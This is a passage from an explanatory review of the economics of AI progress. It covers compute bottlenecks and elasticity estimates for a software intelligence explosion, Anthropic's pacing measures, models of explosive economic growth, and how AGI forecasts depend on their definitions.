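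Parts of the software can also be slow to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most with algorithms whose results are easy to check. If two processes each use half of a model's computing power, and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, the total falls by about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. Some programs also have little room left to improve. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the neglected parts as well.

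### Computing power for experiments

A standard formula from economics shows how much extra research labour can achieve when the number of chips for experiments is fixed:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is research output.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems do it.
- K is the computing power available for experiments.
- a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1.
- ρ, the Greek letter rho, sets how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ).

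If a = 0.5, K = 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, which means ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). One unit of labour gives an output of 1, nine units give 1.8, and a million give just under 2, so even unlimited labour can only double output. The table shows what happens at other elasticities, with the same a and K.

| Elasticity | ρ | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
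|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used. There is no ceiling at 1 or above, and above 1 labour becomes a good replacement for chips.

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips faces a ceiling on its research effort, and its progress would eventually slow because ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion driven by software alone would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which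 they consider fairly implausible.

In practice, companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Since doubling both inputs doubles output, the ceiling on output rises as computing capacity (K) grows. A low elasticity would therefore cap a software-only acceleration, but progress would continue at a pace that depended on how fast companies could add chips.

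### Estimates of the elasticity

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that limited computing power would hold back self-improvement. They found no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing, where it is about 0.7 between workers and equipment. They thought a similar figure in AI would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson (2025) quotes their reasoning in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and calculates that this figure would limit progress in AI software to about six times its present pace. He finds that estimates from elsewhere in the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

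Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI itself. They collected figures on staff, pay, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. If a company buys far more computing power per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to researchers, the two are easy to substitute for each other.

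When the paper measured computing power directly, it estimated an elasticity of 2.58, far above the threshold of 1. When it instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, because what works in a tiny model may not work in a huge one, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that no amount of extra labour could make up for a missing experiment.

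Both results come from the same trends. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they needed raw computing power, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, as people do with a good substitute. If they needed full-scale experiments, they were spending more on something whose price had risen, because they could not do without it.

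The data cannot show which description is right, and they are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but could badly distort it if the true ratio changed over the years. The high estimate also depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

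A year later, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham. The paper calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It examines how much more productive research becomes when models improve, without estimating the elasticity. It measures models in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Using rough historical figures, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive, progress would accelerate without any growth in chips or staff.

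They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about what 16 successive gains of 9% would produce. Gains of 15% would have made them more than nine times as productive. The tenfold gain in labour that Cotra inferred for Anthropic in November also falls short, because in her model it produces only about three times the research output.

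This calculation suggests that AI was not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration, even if it was speeding up research while companies added chips. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point has been rising. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck ahead at Anthropic.

### Whether experiments have to be large

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from periods when the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. When eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, their median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

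Laboratories could also get more out of the same chips in several ways:

- **Smaller experiments.** If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can run a thousand for the price of one.
- **Better choice of experiments.** If half of all runs are going to fail, and researchers can recognise these a tenth of the way through, stopping them early saves 45% of the computing power.
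- **More efficient code.** Software that needs half as much computation for the same model lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on it. Better software would then increase both inputs, labour and experiments.

Learning more from small experiments and writing more efficient code would each let AI research go further with the same computing power, but a one-time gain would not remove the limit. Whitfill and Wu point out that making small experiments a thousand times more useful would not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion if they never improved again. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. More efficient code also does not help much if researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, because those models tend to grow to use whatever computing power is available.

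Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because extra researchers could not then have made up for the missing experiments. It is much weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because they could then have made up for some of them.

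A reader of Davidson's post also objected that the formula treats both inputs alike, so if adding labour without chips soon stops helping, adding chips without labour should too. Computing power for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour devoted to leading AI research had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the elasticity were low, most of the extra chips should have been nearly useless. The formula could still be right if chips were extremely scarce at the start, but then hiring more researchers in 2012 would have achieved almost nothing, which the reader found hard to believe.

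Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that computing power is therefore unlikely to block the early stages of an explosion. But the table above suggests that the exact value would matter fairly early. With 10,000 times the labour, research would be 15 times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and 100 times faster at 1. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year.

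### Improvements that need scale

Even a very good algorithm may be worth little without enough chips to run it on. One study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. At small scales, all the improvements they tested or found in the literature added up to less than a 100-fold gain.

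Most of the rest seems to have come from two changes whose value grows with scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the roughly 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 levels of computing power. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 8-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance, and they estimate that it reached several hundredfold at 2023 scale.

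If this pattern continues, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not get the full benefit of new algorithms. It might also overlook the best ones, because they look unimpressive in small tests. The estimates rest on a long extrapolation, since the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights. The estimates also leave out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023.

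Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise C until A also reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. After that, C cannot rise unless T does. Training compute would then set a hard cap on what a model can do, whatever the elasticity of substitution in research.

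They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Erdil and colleagues, mentions that algorithms may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than they create new ones. In that case, a software explosion might make today's AI extremely cheap without making the best AI much better.

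Davidson and Houlden estimated that, after full automation, software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its own limits. A shortage of chips could stop progress long before that.

### Research judgement

AI is still uneven at deciding which experiments to run. METR's staff found little use for the tests that models designed, but AI's judgement is improving on narrower decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from about 50% for models released in 2025.

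Poor judgement also limits what a laboratory gains from running more copies of an AI. METR gave agents a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, then levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and cannot reach higher. The agents' result comes from a single run, but if it is typical, a million copies of one model would be worth much less than their number suggests.

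This limits what any one model can contribute, but the next model may be able to contribute more. The limit would stop an acceleration only if judgement failed to improve along with other abilities. The April comparison is some evidence against that, though choosing between two options is easier than thinking of a good one.

### Data from the real world

AI can write a million mathematics problems overnight and check the answers by computer, but to learn whether a new treatment works, somebody has to treat patients and wait. Faster thinking helps to design the trial, but the patients still take just as long to recover or relapse.

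The importance of this limit depends on how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite a study suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. They think filtering the text used in early training gives a one-time gain. Material for later training, such as practice environments, should be easier to expand, because AI could help build it.

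They think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked abilities such as programming than in broad ones. Scarce data would then delay the feedback loop's effects on medicine or management without stopping the loop itself. The delay could end suddenly if the narrow system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, the ability Byrnes and Patel think is missing.

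### Waiting for training runs

Some steps have to happen one after another. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

If a laboratory spends nine months on research for each new model and three months on the final training run, making the research 100 times faster cuts the time per model from 12 months to about 3.1. New models then arrive nearly four times as often. Further speed-ups in research can't raise the rate above four times the original, because each training run still takes three months.

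The laboratory could respond by training for less time, or by improving a finished model instead of starting again. More efficient algorithms would also produce the same model in a shorter run. A fixed training time limits how often new generations arrive, but not how much better each one is. If every generation took three months and was twice as good as the last, growth would be exponential. It could be faster than exponential if each generation improved by a larger factor than the one before. Long training runs are therefore more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one.

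### Slowing down on purpose

People can also slow AI development deliberately. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

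The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated a much smaller effect. Its model predicts that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay is much shorter than six weeks because research continues during the pause, so Anthropic will have better algorithms when training starts.

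Waiting before using a new model for research would slow the feedback loop more directly. Anthropic will try this for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
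| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are highly uncertain, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They still show that a repeated wait has more effect than a single pause of similar length, because each generation starts its research later and the delays add up. But in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

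All these measures delay an acceleration but set no limit on it. A longer slowdown would need rivals to take part. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

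Lifland also favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit could cap an acceleration, but its effect would depend on the same unknown elasticity of substitution between AI labour and computing power. If AI labour cannot replace large experiments, restricting the chips for those experiments would hold back even a laboratory with unlimited automated researchers. Otherwise, the limit would also have to cover the chips that run the automated researchers.

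Public opposition may restrict computing power even without a deliberate plan to limit it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers can often build elsewhere, so cancellations on this scale are more likely to delay the supply of chips than to cap it.

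## Whether replacing workers would make the economy grow explosively

AI could transform the economy without an intelligence explosion. Even if it stopped improving as soon as it could do every job as well as a person, companies could make more workers much as they now make more machines. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) argues that labour has been the bottleneck in the industrial age because people could reproduce capital but not workers. AGI and robots would make labour reproducible too.

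*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains why full replacement matters so much. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1, adding machines cannot sustain growth unless technology also keeps making workers more productive. If it is above 1, adding machines alone can sustain growth.

Economists usually call growth explosive when it is about ten times as fast as today's. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, cites a threshold of 30% a year for world output, a rate at which the economy would double every 2.6 years. A constant 30% a year is exponential growth, so explosive growth in this sense does not require doubling times to shrink.

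### Doubling the workforce every year

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He starts with 100 million AI workers, roughly one for each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 that he expects to exist in 2030. He puts them all in the United States for simplicity, and doubles their number every year. He then uses a standard formula for output:

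Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

- Y is the economy's output.
- A is the level of technology.
- K is capital, such as buildings and machines.
- L is labour, whether people or AI systems do it.

Cunningham says that doubling labour would raise output by a third in a year. The correct figure is 59%, because 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. But he also assumes that the workforce doubles straight away, which ignores the roughly 160 million people who already work in the US. With them included, the total would rise by 38% in the first year, from 260 million to 360 million, and output would rise by 24%.

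The table corrects both points. The last column assumes that the country invests a fifth of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and its capital was worth three years' output before the AI workers arrived.

| Year | AI workers | Output growth with fixed capital | Output growth with investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 24% | 26% |
| 2 | 400 million | 34% | 37% |
| 3 | 800 million | 43% | 48% |
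| 5 | 3.2 billion | 54% | 64% |
| 10 | 102 billion | 59% | 91% |

Capital then grows too, because a larger economy can build more of it. Cunningham expects output to be doubling roughly every year "pretty soon", but at ordinary rates of investment, reaching that pace would take about a decade. Growth in the first year would still be about ten times the US average.

He also expects technology to improve faster. If the number of researchers grew by 100% a year instead of 5%, productivity would grow 20 times as fast. Productivity normally grows by about 1% a year, so it would then grow by about 20% a year, close to what Epoch AI's estimates for the US economy imply.

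The least secure assumption is that the number of AI workers could keep doubling every year. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100 million of them would use about 14% of the electricity the US now generates. By the fifth year, 3.2 billion would need about four and a half times what the US generates now. Even if AI work took a quarter as much energy by then, it would need slightly more than the current US supply.

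### How fast factories could copy themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes a more detailed approach, using input-output tables. These record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and chips, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow by reinvesting what it makes.

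| Case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About a year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | Closer to two years |

Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Robots could staff them, and they need not be expensive. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth would hardly slow, because robots and chips make up a small part of total output.

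These doubling times apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its production after AGI arrives, because it has few robots and too few machine tools to build them quickly. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. In the meantime, goods could become more expensive and factories might hire more people.

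The calculation assumes no new technology, so it probably underestimates growth. But it could overestimate growth, because the tables show what an industry buys but not whether it can find a site, get a permit or connect to the grid. Most of the output would be machinery, materials and energy, so the calculation is a poor guide to how quickly people's living standards would rise.

### Exponential growth or faster

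Binder's automated economy grows exponentially because nothing in his calculation shortens the doubling time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which the doubling time does shrink. Automation advances as data accumulate, and the economy reinvests its output in capital such as robots and data centres. Either process alone produces only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other until output becomes infinite on a definite date, though a real economy could follow this path only for a while.

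Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output grows at the same rate as computing power, with no singularity. People may still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The two models differ mainly because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in *Data-Driven Automation* a larger economy builds more capital. Restrepo's result is also compatible with explosive growth, since output would eventually double every year if computing power did.

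### When some tasks still need people

Cunningham's result requires AI that can do every task. He summarises a 2019 paper by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, which found that automating tasks one by one can leave growth at ordinary rates if the tasks strongly complement one another.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose every product needs the same amount of every task, AI does its tasks in unlimited quantities, and all workers move to the tasks that remain. Output is then:

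Y = L / (1 − b)

- L is the number of workers.
- b is the share of tasks that AI does, if each task would take people the same time.

If AI takes over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year. After 35 years AI does half of all tasks, but growth has stayed at an ordinary rate because output is still limited by how fast people can do the other half. Aghion, Jones and Jones also found that gradually automating research tasks in the same way could cause explosive growth.

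Binder uses similar arithmetic to answer the general worry about leftover tasks. If people have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then. But this argument holds only if people who lose their jobs can do the tasks that are left. If AI replaces accountants but the economy is short of surgeons, production could stall much sooner.

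Other economists have suggested which tasks might remain. The economist Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit innovation even with unlimited intelligence, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the main limit to be people's capacity to check AI's work, because computing power makes the work cheaper but checking it still takes human time. They warn that AI checkers could miss the same errors as the AI they check, and that firms will be tempted to skip the checking. Reported output could then rise sharply even though much of it was worthless.

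Cunningham answers that if production still needs people, AGI in his sense has not arrived. This follows from his definition but makes his prediction harder to apply. A system could meet Legg's standard for minimal AGI, or METR's definition based on non-physical work, and still leave several of these bottlenecks in place. His answer also doesn't cover experiments, because a clinical trial takes time even if no human works on it.

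### Whether AI can run an organisation

Another candidate for the missing ability is coordination. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish it from competence, meaning skill at particular tasks. In their example, output per worker in a firm is:

F/m = C × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

- F is the firm's output and m is its number of workers, human or AI.
- C is the firm's competence.
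- y is its workers' average ability to coordinate.

The middle part of the formula is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last part is the net effect of having more colleagues. If y is below 1, meetings and misunderstandings eventually outweigh what colleagues contribute, and the firm's best size is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1 workers, which is six when y is 0.75 and 174 when y is 0.99. If y is above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, so a single giant AI firm could take over a large market.

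More competence makes every firm more productive but does not change its best size. Imas and colleagues think this helps explain why AI has improved so much while the economy has changed so little. They cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because the agents misunderstood one another, lost information or did not check their work properly.

In one version of the example, AI that matches the average human at both competence and coordination leaves all 14 people employed. But the pay of coders and writers falls by 30%, because cheap copies of the AI add to supply, so Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. In another version, AI gets steadily better at coordinating, and all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs almost at once, when y is only about 0.85. A long period of stable employment would therefore be weak evidence that jobs were safe.

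Imas and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations. Their model compares economies at different levels of AI but does not estimate how long it takes to get from one level to another, so it cannot predict a growth rate. Explosive growth also does not seem to need coordination above the human level. If AI could run a firm of seven as well as people do, investors could set up millions of such firms. Better coordination would determine whether a few giant firms replaced these small ones.

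### What forecasters expect

Most experts expect nothing close to explosive growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey covered three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers. Robots can also help in any home or factory.

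The scenario describes what AI could do, not how widely it is used. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts for annual US growth, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Group | 2045–49, all scenarios considered | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
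|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Skilled forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Cunningham objects that these answers do not fit the rapid scenario. That scenario seems to him close to his definition of AGI and leaves another 20 years for progress after 2030, yet the experts expect growth to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario. Some people defend the low medians by saying that AGI might either raise or lower output. Cunningham replies that the low end of the forecasts should then be lower in the rapid scenario, but it is higher. The published figures support him at least for 2030, when the economists' combined 10th percentile is 1.21% in the rapid scenario and 0.73% overall.

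Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The scenario's AI can do "most" tasks, while Cunningham's AGI can do all of them. But AI that did just half of all tasks would let output double, according to the formula for leftover tasks. Spread over 20 years, that doubling would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, while the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is only one point above their overall forecast. The economists must also expect employers to leave much of AI's ability unused, or something else to hold output back.

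Karger and colleagues found, contrary to what Cunningham had argued in 2025, that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI and less about how soon it would arrive. This is good evidence that they disagree about more than timelines, though people who answer the same question may still imagine different systems. Imas told the Dwarkesh Podcast that individual forecasts by economists like him "are not necessarily very useful". In a RAND model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, which is well above what the economists expect but far from explosive.

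### Decades of adoption

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that some economists expected a long delay between AI becoming capable and businesses benefiting from it. Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. US cities had electric power stations in the 1880s, but factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s, after owners redesigned them around many small motors instead of one big engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons.

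Cunningham argues that even this would not prevent explosive growth. Suppose actual output closes only about 3.4% of its gap with potential output each year, so that half the gap would remain after 20 years if potential output stayed constant. If potential output instead doubles every year, then after five years it is 32 times its starting level and actual output has nearly tripled.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption favours his conclusion. The gap becomes so large that closing 3.4% of it in the fifth year means adding slightly more than the entire original economy in 12 months. If businesses can build and reorganise only so much in a year, a larger gap would not make them adopt AI faster.

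Binder argues that AI workers would arrive more like an influx of skilled staff than like the spread of cars or trains. This is persuasive for office work that already happens online, but less so for physical work, which requires building robots first. He thinks slow adoption could delay explosive growth by a few years but not stop it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

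### Limits that full automation would not remove

Regulation could restrict growth even if AI could do everything. Cunningham and Binder both think the profits would be too large to resist, and Binder adds that robot factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them. But rich cities have restricted housebuilding for decades at great economic cost, so large potential gains do not always persuade governments to loosen their rules. A country might loosen them sooner if it feared falling behind a rival militarily.

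Land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth too, as Cunningham accepts. Binder thinks that limit is far away. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would barely slow growth. Oil would run short once the economy was several times larger, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could replace it.

Automation also needs funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings finance part of today's investment, so automation that cuts wages can undermine its own funding. Suppose the owners of capital earn 40% of national income and save half of it, and continued automation costs 25% of national income a year. The owners' savings come to 20% of national income, so workers have to supply the other 5%. If the owners' share of income rises to 60%, their savings come to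 30%, which is enough to fund continued automation without workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman call this point "breakaway".

Finally, people may prefer to get some services from other people. Korinek expects these services to become the bottleneck in the human economy as machine-made goods keep getting cheaper. Cunningham doubts that the preference is strong, since people have spent 200 years replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings. He also notes that the output of everything else could still double every year.

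But GDP might not show an industrial explosion, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If machine-made goods doubled every year and took half of all spending, while the amount of human services stayed the same, GDP would grow by about 41% a year. If machine-made goods became so cheap that they took only 5% of spending, GDP would grow by 3.5% a year, the same rate the economists forecast for the rapid scenario. They gave other reasons for their forecast, but GDP growth that modest would not rule out an industrial explosion.

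## How forecasts depend on the definition

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the definition used. According to Cotra (2026) in *Six milestones for AI automation*, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The widest gap comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For every occupation, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

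Two earlier surveys in the series found the same pattern. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, reported a 50% chance of automating every occupation within 122 years.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, so the gap need not mean that any individual gave contradictory dates. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but the two sets of questions differed by more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking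 about hard cases may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said to ignore adoption.

The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. The published date of 2047 therefore combines one forecast of about 2040 with another of about 2057. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

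A slightly higher threshold can also add decades to a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could do 99% within 50 years.

These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three years later. The jobs they most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics. In the later survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. That figure cannot be used to update the 2047 date directly, because the scenario covers "most" tasks, a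 lower standard than "every".

### Forecasts in 2026

Individual forecasters now give much earlier dates, but for different milestones. Shane Legg gives a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do what people can typically do, will arrive before 2028 (Digg, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with him, expects AGI within three years, but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026). Almost no human could pass this test, so his standard is closer to Legg's "full AGI".

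*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, together with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind.

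| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Hassabis, October | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Cotra, April | Adequacy in AI research: some progress without people | By about 2028, possibly already |
| Cotra, April | Parity in AI research: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | About two years after adequacy |
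| Cotra, April | Supremacy in AI research: people only slow it down | Within a year of parity |
| Cotra, January | A self-sufficient AI population, close to adequacy in AI production | Possible by early 2031; more likely than not by early 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
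| Erdil, November | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody slows development substantially on purpose.

Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's, but his milestone is also easier, so the two could agree completely about the technology. Forecasts can also give the same number of years without agreeing. In January 2025 Amodei projected that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. Hassabis gave the same range, but he gave it 21 months later and defined his milestone differently.

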